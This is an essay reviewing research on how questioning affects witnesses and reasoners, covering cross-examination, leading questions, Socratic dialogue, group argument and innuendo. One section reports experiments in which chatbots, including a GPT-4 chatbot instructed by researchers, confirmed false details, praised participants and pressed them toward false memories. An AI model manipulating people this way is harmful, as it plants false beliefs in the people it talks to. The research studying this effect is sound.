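In the first experiment, people answered negative and double negative questions less accurately than simple ones. In the second, only negative questions clearly lowered accuracy. Leading questions did not lower accuracy in either experiment. In the first, 72.6% of answers were right when a leading question suggested something false, compared with 72.7% for simple questions. In the second, people answered leading questions more accurately than simple ones.

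In the first experiment, cross-examined participants changed 31.9% of their correct answers and 53.1% of their incorrect ones. Because about 77% of their answers had been correct to begin with, they made 724 correct answers wrong and corrected only 369 wrong ones, and their accuracy fell to about 65%. At those rates of change, accuracy would have risen only in a group that started below about 62%.

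Most of that fall may have had little to do with cross-examination. A control group of 30 people, who answered simple questions both times, went from about 73% correct to 65%, a drop of 9 percentage points, compared with 12 for the people who faced the trickier questions. The control group was small, so the 3-point difference is only a rough estimate, but it is far below the 32% loss rate one would report without a control group.

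The best result for leading questions also needs some correction, because it excludes the 66 people who accepted the false suggestion. In the second experiment, leading questions with feedback appeared to produce the most accurate answers, but only people who rejected the suggestion received feedback. Of those 255 people, 13 gave in to the feedback and about 95% stayed with the right answer. If the 66 excluded people are counted as wrong, accuracy drops to about 75%.

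This does not affect the result for leading questions without feedback, though that result could have other explanations. Every leading question in the second experiment suggested something false, so a suspicious participant could have answered them correctly by saying no to all of them. After the first experiment, the researchers had wondered whether so many odd questions had put people on their guard, so they made 16 of the 20 questions in the second experiment simple. Leading questions still did no harm. The researchers thought it more likely that the first test, taken soon after the photographs, had strengthened people's memories.

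These experiments do not show that adults would keep their correct answers when questioned by a determined barrister. A leading question on a screen puts little pressure on someone who can answer no and move on, while a barrister who wants a different answer can keep asking about the same point in different ways. The students in the barrister's experiment had also had four weeks to forget. Because the experiments differed in so many ways and the earlier study had no control group, we can't tell which difference mattered most.

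### Why witnesses give way

Negative questions seem to produce wrong answers mainly by confusing people. Participants in the first online experiment took an average of 7.6 seconds to answer a simple question, 10.2 for a negative one and 13.6 for a double negative. Few of them used the space provided to explain their answers, but those who did were more accurate, especially on the questions with negatives. Some people evidently knew that the lockers were blue but mixed up "yes" and "no". They would be recorded as having changed their answer, although they had neither changed their minds nor tried to please anyone.

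Their confidence did not reflect this, since they were about as sure of their answers to negative questions as to simple ones. Children have the same difficulty. Perry and colleagues asked children and adolescents questions about a short video, some in plain language and some in lawyers' language. More than 90% could correctly tell whether they had understood a plain question. When they believed they had understood a lawyer's question, only 54% were right. Such questions are common in practice. *Intermediaries and cross examination resilience in children* cites studies of court transcripts from five countries in which lawyers relied heavily on closed, suggestive, repeated and complex questions.

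Doubt, by contrast, can change what a person believes. In both online experiments, people were more likely to change answers they had been less sure of. Each ten-percentage-point drop in confidence raised the odds of a change by 13% in the first experiment and 10% in the second. This helps a witness if the answers she doubts are the wrong ones. People whose first confidence ratings separated their right answers from their wrong ones were more likely to improve their accuracy in the second test, although measures of this kind explained no more than a tenth of the differences between people.

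A leading question can also supply a detail to someone whose memory has a gap. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews fifty years of research on the misinformation effect, in which people who receive false information after an event later report it as something they remember. In a 1974 experiment, people who had watched a film of a car accident gave higher speed estimates when asked about cars that "smashed into" each other than when asked about cars that "hit" each other. A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were also more likely to report seeing broken glass, although the film showed none.

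How much people noticed at the time may greatly affect whether a leading question misleads them. In *Perceptual Load Affects Eyewitness Accuracy and Susceptibility to Leading Questions*, Murphy and Greene (2016) showed 111 visitors to a university a short film of a theft from an office. They asked some whether they had seen "a stapler" and others whether they had seen "the stapler", wrongly implying there was one. This change of one word reduced correct answers from 91% to 74% when the office was sparsely furnished, and from 83% to 17% when it was cluttered. When they repeated the experiment with 270 students, the wording again seemed to mislead people more in the cluttered office (correct answers fell from 58% to 28%, compared with 83% to 76% in the sparse one), but the difference between the offices was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests they had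 run.

These people had not answered any question about the stapler before the misleading one. The participants in the online cross-examinations had already committed to an answer about the lockers, which may be why leading questions affected them so little. A witness who has never thought about a detail has no correct answer to give up, so experiments on false suggestions do not by themselves measure how often witnesses give up correct answers.

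Witnesses' answers do not always reflect what they believe. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, gave people false statements, supposedly from other witnesses, about a traffic sign in a video of a car accident. Misled participants chose the correct sign less often. When the test offered more options and let people bet points on their answers, the effect became smaller but did not disappear. Some participants had probably been reporting what they thought the experimenters wanted, while others remembered the wrong sign or could no longer recall the right one.

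Deference is easier to see in children. In research that Zajac and colleagues review, five- and six-year-olds whose teachers rated them low in self-esteem, self-confidence and assertiveness did particularly badly under cross-examination. Intelligence, memory and language ability made little difference within the normal range. This pattern is consistent with the children remembering the event but finding it hard to contradict an adult.

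*Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules* reports a similar result. Children were right 85% of the time when an interviewer questioned them appropriately and 59% of the time when the questions were suggestive. Under suggestive questioning, those who corrected the interviewer did better, and those who tended to say that they didn't know did worse. The children decided for themselves whether to correct the interviewer, so perhaps those with better memories were more willing to do so.

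Fatigue probably contributes as well, but there is little direct evidence for this. Children in real cases sometimes face questions for several hours, or over more than one day. The experiments by Zajac and her colleagues used at most 40 questions, because keeping children much longer would be unethical. A tired witness may lose track of what she has said, or agree in order to go home. If so, the experiments underestimate how often witnesses give up correct answers in court.

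### Misleading questions from a chatbot

In the chatbot version of these experiments, the questioner can also comment on every answer. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security-camera film of an armed robbery. Fifty of them, the control group, then went straight to the memory test. The other 150 first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these was about a security camera in front of the store where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

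Fifty people answered these questions on a written form. Another 50 answered them for a scripted chatbot that made no comment. The last 50 answered them for a chatbot running on OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to comment on each answer and treat the false details as facts. If someone agreed that there was a camera where the robbers left the car, this chatbot confirmed it, described what the camera might have recorded, and praised the person's attention to detail.

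The memory test asked directly about the false details. The table gives the average share of the five details that people accepted as true.

| Before the memory test | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not mislead people reliably more than the written form did, so talking to a machine made little difference by itself. The chatbot that commented misled them more than either, which suggests its comments added to the effect of the questions. Its effect seemed just as strong a week later, and Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories formed this way may be more stable. But by then the control group accepted nearly twice as many false details as before, which shrank the gap between the two groups from about 26 percentage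 points to 16.

In one exchange, the chatbot came close to questioning a participant out of a correct belief. When the chatbot asked about a robber with a tattoo, the participant said they were not sure there had been one. The chatbot replied that this did not match the records, that a tattoo would have been easy to miss, and that few people had noticed it. In the memory test, the participant reported seeing a tattoo. But participants answered no questions about the robbery before the misleading ones, so the experiment cannot show how often people gave up a correct memory.

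In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, and others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot produced more false recollections than the misleading summary did. According to PsyPost's news report on the study, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the misleading versions also made people less confident about what they remembered correctly. The researchers tested memory only straight afterwards, and their chatbot discussed an article instead of examining a witness.

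A chatbot that asks fair questions can help witnesses. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), witnesses who first gave a brief account to a chatbot remembered more in a later interview with a person. HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026) describes research in which children who had watched a mock event gave more detailed answers to interviewers based on language models than to human ones. The false memories in the robbery experiment came from false questions and from comments designed to mislead, both of which a human interviewer could also use.

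### From memories to arguments

Negatives in a question should confuse people judging arguments in almost the same way they confuse witnesses. Someone who correctly believes that a drug does not work can be as unsure whether to say yes or no to "Is it not right that the drug does not work?" as a witness who remembers blue lockers is when asked a similarly worded question about them. In both cases the questioner can get a wrong answer without changing what the person believes.

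Other parts of the evidence apply less well, because the questioners in these experiments hardly argued. They told children that someone had put them up to it, or told adults that most people remembered purple lockers. They did not lead anyone through plausible premises to a contradiction, as Socrates did, so we can learn little from the results about how people respond when they can see a reason to change their minds.

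Witnesses also have less reason than lay judges to defer to their questioners. A child who has been to the police station knows more about her visit than an interviewer who was not there, so she has good reason to trust herself. A lay judge knows less about the subject than the questioner, and it is often sensible to take the word of someone who knows more, so he might give up correct answers more readily than a witness would. But he can sometimes ask for the argument in writing and look for a mistake, whereas a witness can't see the robbery again.

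Whether people later return to the correct answer is the hardest thing to predict. The children could answer correctly a week later because they still remembered their visit. The man who had watched a friend play hundreds of rounds of the Monty Hall game can likewise remember how often switching won. But someone who once read the right answer and has forgotten why it is right may have no comparable memory to rely on. He will also remember agreeing to each step of the argument against it, and a week without the questioner may not be enough to change his mind back.

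## Do questions about reasons make people drop correct opinions?

Asking people for their reasons often makes them less sure that they understand a subject, but it doesn't reliably change their opinions. On problems with a provable answer, people who have worked out the right answer almost never give it up after reading an argument against it. However, the experiments mostly left out people who were right without knowing why, and a skilled questioner would probably change their minds more easily.

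### A geometry lesson made of questions

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, and asks a slave boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says twice as long. Socrates draws that square, and the boy works out that its area is sixteen, not eight. The side must therefore be longer than two feet and shorter than four, so he tries three, which gives nine. He then admits that he doesn't know, and further questions lead him to the right answer.

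Socrates now puts four copies of the original square together to make one large square, and draws a diagonal across each small one so that the four diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. The boy agrees that each diagonal cuts a small square in half. The tilted square contains four of these halves, so its area is eight, and its side is the diagonal of the original square. Socrates tells Meno that all the answers were the boy's own.

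The boy contributes less than that suggests. Socrates draws the diagonal, and the boy only agrees with what Socrates says it does or adds small numbers. When Socrates asks how large the tilted square is, the boy says he doesn't understand, and Socrates has to break the question into smaller ones. *Curiosity as Non Sequitur of Socratic Questioning* quotes the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who called the scene "one of the great frauds in the history of education".

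Socrates also gets the boy to agree to things that are false. While the boy still thinks the side should be four feet long, Socrates asks whether four lines of that length will make a space of eight feet, and then whether the figure he has drawn is the eight-foot one. The boy says yes both times. Only the next few questions, which make him count, reveal the mistake. If Socrates had stopped before them, the boy would have been surer of a wrong answer.

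Modern students respond much as the boy did. Goldin, Pezzatti and colleagues (2011), in *From ancient Greece to modern education*, turned the dialogue into 50 standard questions and put them to educated adults and adolescents. Battro (2012), one of the researchers, writes in *Neurosciences and the human person* that an experimenter questioned 58 high school and college students one at a time, with pen and paper for the figures. On 28 of the questions, every student gave the same answer as the boy. Where the boy had made a mistake, the vast majority of students made the same mistake, although many others were possible.

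A teacher who can predict the answers can plan a whole lesson around them. Predicting the answers would help a questioner with a false conclusion in mind just as much, because he could prepare each question knowing the reply.

The students agreed to every step of the argument and reached the right answer, yet a few minutes later almost half of them failed when the experimenter asked them to double a square of a different size. Battro describes this as a return to the old error.

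Goldin, Pedroncini and Sigman (2017), in *Producing or reproducing reasoning*, found a similar split in a classroom. At a science camp, 41 teenagers attended a 40-minute lesson built from 23 of the questions, while 40 others did a quiet activity. Afterwards, 57% of the first group could double a square, compared with none of the second. The 57% excludes nine teenagers who couldn't answer the lesson's last question, and counting them as failures brings the share below half.

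The teenagers who succeeded could apply what they had learned to other problems. They solved 63% of a set that called for similar reasoning about diagonals. The rest of the class solved 17%, hardly more than the 11% solved by the teenagers who had no lesson.

### Could questions lead the boy back to a falsehood?

Suppose another questioner meets the boy the next day and draws the same two-foot square. He asks how far an ant walks from one corner to the opposite corner if it keeps to the sides. The boy says four feet. The questioner then draws a staircase between the same two corners and asks whether the ant would walk further along it. It wouldn't, because the flat parts still add up to two feet and so do the upright ones. The boy agrees that the same is true with ten steps or a thousand.

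"As the steps get smaller, does the staircase get closer to the diagonal?" It does. "When the steps are too small to see, is there any difference between the staircase and the diagonal?" The boy can't think of one. "Then the diagonal is four feet long," says the questioner, "and you agreed yesterday that a four-foot side makes a square of sixteen feet, not eight."

The diagonal is really about 2.83 feet long. The boy's last answer is wrong because the staircase gets closer to the diagonal in position but not in direction. However small the steps are, each one still goes along and then up, while the diagonal follows the shorter, straight path. Most adults would find this hard to explain on the spot, and the questioner used one of the boy's own correct answers against him.

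If the boy understood yesterday's lesson, he doesn't need to find the mistake in the argument about staircases. He can point to the tilted square, count its four halves and say that its area is eight. If he remembers only that the answer was "the diagonal", his only reason to doubt the new argument is that he agreed to a different one the day before. About half of the students in the experiments may also have remembered only the answer, although the researchers tested what the students had learned and did not try to argue them out of it.

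### Explaining how a policy works

A questioner can sometimes make people doubt that they understand something by asking them to explain it, without offering any argument. People commonly believe they know how a toilet or a toaster works until they try to describe it step by step, and then they rate their understanding lower. Psychologists call this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

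Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) applied the idea to politics in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. They asked people to explain in detail how particular policies would produce their effects. Afterwards, these people thought they understood the policies less well and took more moderate positions on them. People who had instead listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate.

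The change in opinions has not replicated well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) closely repeated the experiments three times in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. Participants again rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a policy, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. So people can discover that they don't understand how a policy works and still support it. This can be reasonable, since someone may know that a policy worked elsewhere without knowing how.

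Even if the original result had held up, it would not show that people dropped correct beliefs. The policies had no agreed right answer, and a moderate position is not more likely to be true just because it is moderate.

Feeling ignorant may still affect whom people listen to. Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, asked 204 Americans how far they agreed with two statements, including that trade with China makes most Americans better off. They then told some participants how 100 economists had answered, and told others that 100 members of the public had given those same answers. Both groups moved towards the majority view, but those told about economists moved no further than those told about the public, although 55% said they trusted economists' opinions on such matters.

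In later experiments, participants who first had to explain, step by step, how something worked then revised their opinions more in response to economists than to the public. This happened even when the explanation was unrelated to the economic question, but not when participants had only copied out a block of text.

The unrelated explanations taught participants nothing about trade or taxes, so they probably lowered participants' general confidence in their own knowledge. That was useful in this experiment because Meyers and colleagues had taken the figures from a panel of economists. But a questioner could use the same two steps to support a false claim. He could ask a patient to explain how her drug works, wait for her to get stuck, and then mention that specialists have stopped prescribing it. If she can't check what the specialists think, her lowered confidence makes her easier to mislead.

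### Judgements that outlast their reasons

People can be even more stubborn about moral questions. Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000), in *Moral Dumbfounding*, interviewed students about a story in which a brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. Most students said this was wrong. When they gave a reason, such as the risk of a disabled child or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled it out. Many students dropped one reason after another but kept the judgement, and some admitted they could not explain it.

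Haidt and his colleagues took this as evidence that the judgement comes from intuition and that people look for reasons afterwards. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) dispute this in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, named after the siblings in the story. They found that many participants did not believe the assurance that no harm would follow. Someone who thinks the siblings would probably suffer eventually still has a reason, even though the interviewer has ruled it out. When Royzman and his colleagues excluded such people, few of the remaining participants condemned the siblings without any reason.

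The interviewer believed he had answered all of the student's reasons, but the student had only stopped arguing with the terms of the story. Someone questioning a lay judge can make the same mistake when the judge falls silent. The judge can make it too, if he takes his own silence as proof that he had no good reason.

One well-chosen case can change a moral belief more easily than a series of rebuttals can. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015), participants strongly agreed with a utilitarian principle, roughly that one should do whatever produces the best overall result. They then considered a dilemma in which almost everyone judges it wrong to act on that principle. Afterwards they agreed with the principle less, and the change was still there several hours later.

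As in the elenchus, the participants' own answers conflicted. They mostly kept their judgement about the dilemma and gave up the principle. The students who heard about the siblings also kept their judgement of the case and gave up their general reasons. If people usually do this, a questioner will find it easier to attack a general belief with a vivid example than to attack a judgement about a single case by asking for principles.

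Outside ethics, that tendency could lead people to give up correct beliefs. A single exception refutes the claim that a drug never works, but not the claim that it does no better than a placebo on average. A judge who rightly believes the second claim may abandon it after hearing about one patient who recovered, because the story feels like a counterexample.

Neither moral experiment shows how often questioning makes people drop correct beliefs, because philosophers still disagree about whether the utilitarian principle is correct. Participants who came to doubt it may have lost a correct belief or corrected a mistake.

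### Problems with a provable answer

Logic and arithmetic puzzles avoid this difficulty. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave this puzzle and two similar ones to 42 students in Paris. After answering each puzzle, students read a short argument from an earlier participant and could then change their answer. The arguments were printed and contained no phrases such as "it's obvious", so students couldn't judge how confident the writer had been.

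The researchers then gave this puzzle to people recruited online. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people say that it can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

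The table shows how often people changed their answers. The first row counts answers and the other rows count people, because each student in the first row solved three puzzles.

| Puzzle and arguments | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and two others; one opposing argument | 0 of 35 | 18 of 40 |
| Marriage puzzle; one opposing argument | 0 of 19 | 65 of 166 |
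| Marriage puzzle; one argument for each answer | 0 of 5 | 21 of 50 |
| Marriage puzzle; opposing argument picked at random | 0 of 20 | 41 of 83 |
| Altered marriage puzzle; one argument for each answer | 1 of 26 | Not reported |

Overall, people gave up 1 of 105 right answers and corrected 43% of the wrong ones. Guessing can explain at most a few of the corrections, since 62 of the 65 people in the largest group who switched to the right answer could also give a valid reason for it. People with above-average confidence in their wrong answer changed it about as often as the others.

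The altered puzzle asks whether a married person is looking at another married person. The answer really can't be determined, because it depends on whether Linda is married. Participants read the same two arguments as before, including the one for "yes", which was no longer valid. If people had been responding to its style, many should have accepted it, but only one person did.

These loss rates are far lower than those for witnesses under cross-examination. However, Trouche and colleagues counted people as right on the original marriage puzzle only if they also gave a correct justification. In the largest experiment, this excluded nine people who had said "yes" for some other reason. The researchers had good grounds for excluding lucky answers, because they wanted to know whether people who understand a problem can convince others. But like those nine people, a lay judge often has the right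 answer and can't prove it, and the experiment doesn't show how many such people would have abandoned it.

The altered puzzle is closer to his situation, because its obvious answer is also the right one, and a person can choose it without much thought. It is encouraging that 25 out of 26 people kept that answer. But they had also read an argument for it, which a questioner trying to change their minds would be unlikely to offer.

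### When people talk it over

Discussion gives people with the right answer a chance to defend it. Trouche and colleagues had 98 Swiss students solve the marriage puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share who were right rose from 22% to 63%. In all 11 groups that started with at least one correct member, every member ended with the correct answer. In four of these groups, the most confident member had started with the wrong answer.

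The researchers didn't know how to classify one further group and left it out of these figures. One of its students had solved the puzzle, but the group ended with the wrong answer, arguing that widowers and people in civil unions are neither clearly married nor clearly unmarried. The objection is reasonable, but on a strict count, a student still gave up the official answer along with the group because of doubt about what "married" means.

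The right answer can also spread through larger groups. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, put 226 students in Lyon into 12 groups of about 19. Half the groups could discuss the puzzles with their neighbours, and the others could only look at their neighbours' answers. Discussion spread the correct answer through the groups, in one case from only 2 of 14 students, but looking at answers did not help. One group in which nobody had found the answer stayed wrong to the end.

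A correct answer persuades many more people when the argument for it is complete. In an online experiment, Claidière and colleagues showed people who had the wrong answer either a complete argument for the right one or an incomplete one, such as the remark that Linda's marital status doesn't matter. The complete argument changed the minds of 49.6% and the incomplete one 22.2%, so a person who is right but can explain only part of the reason will convince fewer than half as many people as someone who can explain it fully. Of the 59 people whom a complete argument persuaded, 20 could not give one themselves afterwards, so they held a correct belief that they couldn't fully defend.

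In other experiments, confidence had more influence on the answers people adopted. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), cited by Trouche and colleagues, had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. The figures don't show how many of those seven pairs included someone who began with the right answer. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that people who were the only ones with the right answer sometimes kept it to themselves because they weren't sure of it. Trouche and colleagues suspect that some people with the right answer in such experiments had guessed it, and so had no argument to offer.

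### Are people good judges of arguments?

Hugo Mercier, a co-author of both sets of puzzle experiments, thinks the results reflect a general ability. In *How Gullible Are We*, a review of the evidence, Mercier (2017) argues that people check a message against what they already believe, trust a source according to its competence and goodwill, and examine the arguments. He is arguing against a long tradition that portrays people as too ready to believe what they hear. He reasons that people who accepted harmful messages too easily would be badly adapted to living with others who might want to mislead them.

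Mercier also distinguishes between producing arguments and evaluating them. People often defend their own views with weak reasons but are more demanding when they judge someone else's. This would explain why groups do better than their members do alone, because disagreement makes people spend more time evaluating.

The most serious reply is that the puzzles unusually favored the right answer. They contained everything needed to prove it, and the arguments for the wrong answer came from people who believed it. Anyone who had solved the bat-and-ball puzzle had probably already considered and rejected 10 cents, so they learned nothing new from an argument for it. A skilled questioner would look for an objection the other person had not considered, as the man with the staircase did. Checking a message against existing beliefs gives little protection against such questions, because each step about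 the ant and the stairs agrees with what the boy already believes.

People who can tell good evidence from bad may still find the bad evidence too convincing. Martire, Growns and colleagues (2020), in *Limited not lazy*, combined seven studies in which 746 Americans rated forensic evidence of high or low quality. Participants who strongly endorsed at least one implausible claim about vaccines, global warming or a flat earth found the high-quality evidence more convincing than the low-quality evidence, as the others did, but they rated both kinds more convincing than the others did. The puzzle experiments show that a sound argument persuades more people than an unsound one, but whether a judge keeps a correct belief depends on how much the unsound argument persuades him.

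Mercier's account of when discussion works also implies only partial protection for lay judges, because a questioner may not share their interest in getting the answer right. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, an article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that draws on his work, concludes that groups do better when their members disagree but share that interest.

Finally, the reasons people give are not always the ones they rely on. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (Mercier, 2019) describes an experiment in which American and Japanese participants saw for themselves that an expert was better than they were at a perceptual task. Most adopted the expert's answer, but when they tried to pass it on, only a minority mentioned the expert's competence. Similarly, a patient who trusts a good doctor may defend her advice with a half-remembered fact about the drug. If a questioner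 shows that the fact is wrong, the patient may give up the advice too, even though he accepted it because he trusted the doctor.

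## Can questions put to a witness mislead the people listening?

A lawyer can lead listeners to believe something damaging about a witness by hinting at it in a question, even if she denies it and nobody produces any evidence. Suppose counsel asks the woman who saw the green car, "How much had you drunk that evening?" She had drunk nothing, and she says so. A juror who rightly believed her about the car may still wonder why counsel asked, and may then trust her less.

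### Why a question can sound like evidence

People generally expect speakers to have grounds for what they say. The philosopher Paul Grice counted this among the unspoken rules of conversation. So when one man asks another "Do you still beat your wife?", anyone who expects him to follow the rule will suppose he has reason to believe the other man has beaten her.

Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, tested this with recorded interviews. Four women students each answered two sets of questions. One set was worded as if they were outgoing, with questions such as how they would liven up a party. The other was worded as if they were shy, with questions about things like feeling left out of a group. The researchers then played recordings to male students, who rated how outgoing the woman was from 1 to 7. Some heard only the questions, some only the answers,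 and some both.

| What the listeners heard | Rating, "shy" questions | Rating, "outgoing" questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 3.77 | 4.98 |
| Answers only | 3.49 | 5.47 |
| Questions and answers | 3.66 | 5.25 |

Students who heard no recording gave an average rating of 4.40. Those who heard only the questions, and none of the woman's answers, rated her as shy or outgoing depending on what the interviewer had asked. They noticed that the questions were slanted, but the more biased they thought the questions were, the more extreme their ratings of her were. Swann and colleagues suggest that these students took the slant as a sign that the interviewer already knew what the woman was like.

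In a second experiment, the researchers told some listeners that the interviewer had never met the woman and had picked the questions at random from a fishbowl. Those who then heard only the questions gave almost the same rating after either set, 4.12 and 4.10. So people can ignore a hint if they know that the questioner had no grounds for it.

Jurors rarely know that, and they can reasonably draw some conclusion from a question. Suppose that 10 in every 100 witnesses have been drinking, and that counsel asks about drink in 60% of those cases and in 20% of the others. He will then ask 24 witnesses, of whom 6 had been drinking. A juror who hears the question can reasonably raise his estimate from 10% to 25%, at least until he hears the answer. But if counsel asks every witness about drink, the juror learns nothing from the question, and his estimate should stay at 10%. Someone who sees only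 one trial can't tell which kind of lawyer he is listening to, and a lawyer who understands this can ask the question whatever the facts are.

### Honest answers to slanted questions

Knowing about the fishbowl did not help listeners who also heard the woman's answers. They still rated her 3.81 after the questions about shyness and 4.76 after the questions about being outgoing. Most people can remember both a lively party and a time when they felt left out, so they can answer either set of questions truthfully. Swann and colleagues also reexamined 40 interviews from an earlier study and found that people accepted the assumption behind a leading question 97% of the time, whether or not they had the trait it assumed.

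Once listeners had the answers, they paid little attention to how the interviewer had obtained them. Those who heard both the questions and the answers thought the questions were less biased than did those who heard only the questions.

A lawyer can therefore mislead jurors with answers that are all true. He might ask a witness whether she noticed the car's number plate, the driver's face, the number of passengers, and whether the headlights were on. She says no each time and begins to seem like she saw very little. She may have seen the car's colour clearly, but a juror who has heard her say no four times may not consider that the lawyer chose the questions to get those answers.

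### Denials and objections

A witness can deny what a question implies, or the lawyer on her side can object to it. A mock-jury experiment published in 1990 tested whether either response undoes the question's effect. The 105 participants read about a rape trial in which the cross-examiner's question implied something bad about the reputation of either the alleged victim or an expert witness. Depending on the version, the witness admitted it, the witness denied it, or a lawyer objected.

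The question made the expert less credible even when the expert denied the suggestion or the court upheld the objection. It did not reliably affect the alleged victim's credibility, perhaps because readers could compare her account with the rest of the evidence but had to take the expert's competence largely on trust. But the researchers divided 105 people among at least six versions of the trial, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

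It is not surprising that an objection fails to help, because a court that upholds one decides only that counsel should not have asked the question. The suggestion could still be true, and a juror may even think the objecting lawyer was afraid of the answer.

Newspaper readers respond in a similar way. According to Swann and colleagues' summary of experiments that Wegner and colleagues published in 1981, people tended to think someone guilty whether they had read a question about his guilt or a denial of it. In their example, readers would suspect a man named Maxwell of striking his teacher after reading either "Did Maxwell strike his teacher?" or "Maxwell did not strike his teacher."

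Innuendo of this kind usually does less harm than a plain accusation. Kapferer, writing about rumours and denials, reports that it was less persuasive but still left a bad impression, even when the source had little credibility. In the two studies in *Rape Rumors*, participants read headlines and short articles about sexual assaults at a college they did not know. Those who read a report of a rumour, or a denial of it, were more worried about the college than the control group was, but less worried than those who read that the assaults were a fact.

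People can sometimes discount a question if they know that the questioner is taking sides. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory*, showed people slides of an accident and then asked questions that assumed things the slides had not shown. When the researchers did not attribute the questions to anyone, people later falsely remembered some of these things. When the researchers said that the questions came from the defendant's lawyer, the effect disappeared. But these people had seen the accident and only had to trust their own memories. The readers of the rape trial also knew that an opposing lawyer was asking the questions, and they still thought less of the expert.

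### Can jurors tell when a witness is lying?

Lawyers' questions also expose real weaknesses in testimony, which is the usual defence of cross-examination. But Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022) point out in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony* that when Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", he was talking about telling liars from people who speak the truth.

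Even there, the benefit can be small. Saykaly (2015), in *Assessing the Veracity of Children's Reports*, studied children aged 9 to 12 who gave true or false accounts of an event, some saying that something had happened and others denying it. Young adults then judged whether each child was telling the truth. They were right 49.4% of the time after direct examination and 52.3% after cross-examination, both about the rate expected from guessing.

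Listeners judged the false accounts more accurately after cross-examination. But they may simply have become more suspicious of every child, which would lead them to catch more lies and also wrongly doubt more truthful children. The small change in overall accuracy is consistent with this explanation.

The cross-examination also differed from most in court because it contained no leading questions. Instead, the interviewer made the children think harder, for example by asking for events in reverse order, which should make a lie more difficult to keep up. But children had trouble putting events in sequence whether they went backwards or forwards, so a child who stumbled was not necessarily lying. Overall, 69% of the children kept to their accounts throughout. In Fogliati and Bussey's experiment, cross-examination helped because some coached children took back their lies, but when a child sticks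 to her story, listeners have to judge it some other way.

### Witnesses who are honestly mistaken

Many witnesses who identify the wrong person are not lying. A liar may contradict herself because she has to invent details, but an honest witness with a false memory can describe it consistently and with conviction. She may become more certain if someone tells her that she chose correctly. Lebensfeld and Smalarz cite a review of more than 20 published articles in which about 29% of mistaken witnesses who received such feedback were very confident, compared with about 6% of those who did not.

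Lebensfeld and Smalarz tested whether cross-examination could correct for this. They showed 128 students a short video of a man switching bags at an airport and asked them to pick him out from a set of photographs. For half the students, the set did not include the man, so anyone they chose was the wrong person. The experimenter then told half of each group, "Good job! You got the guy". All the students testified on video, and a second experimenter cross-examined them.

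The cross-examiner asked witnesses whether anyone had commented on their choice. If a witness said yes, the cross-examiner pressed them on whether the comment had changed how certain they were, how good a view they remembered having, and how much attention they remembered paying. The cross-examiner then described research showing that such comments do have these effects, and asked whether the same could have happened to the witness.

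Another 128 people each watched four of the witnesses. Half saw only the direct examination, and the other half also saw the cross-examination. The table shows how often they believed each kind of witness.

| Witness | Direct examination only | With cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no feedback | 66% | 75% |
| Mistaken, no feedback | 36% | 30% |
| Right, told "Good job" | 64% | 72% |
| Mistaken, told "Good job" | 53% | 61% |

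Among witnesses who had received no feedback, listeners believed the accurate ones much more often than the mistaken ones. Feedback narrowed the gap to 11 percentage points, whether or not listeners saw the cross-examination. None of the differences between the two columns was statistically reliable. Different people saw each version, so the figures don't show how many listeners would have given up a correct opinion during the cross-examination.

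When questioned, every witness who had received feedback said so, and 92% eventually accepted that it might have affected them. But witnesses who denied that the feedback had made them more certain were just as certain as those who admitted it, and both groups were more certain than witnesses who had received no feedback. A listener therefore could not tell from their answers whose confidence the feedback had inflated.

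Listeners may also have misunderstood what the comment meant. Lebensfeld and Smalarz suggest that people do not realise how much such comments affect witnesses. They also suggest that listeners may have taken the fact that someone told the witness she was right as evidence that she was. If so, counsel would have made a mistaken identification more convincing by asking about the comment that made it unreliable.

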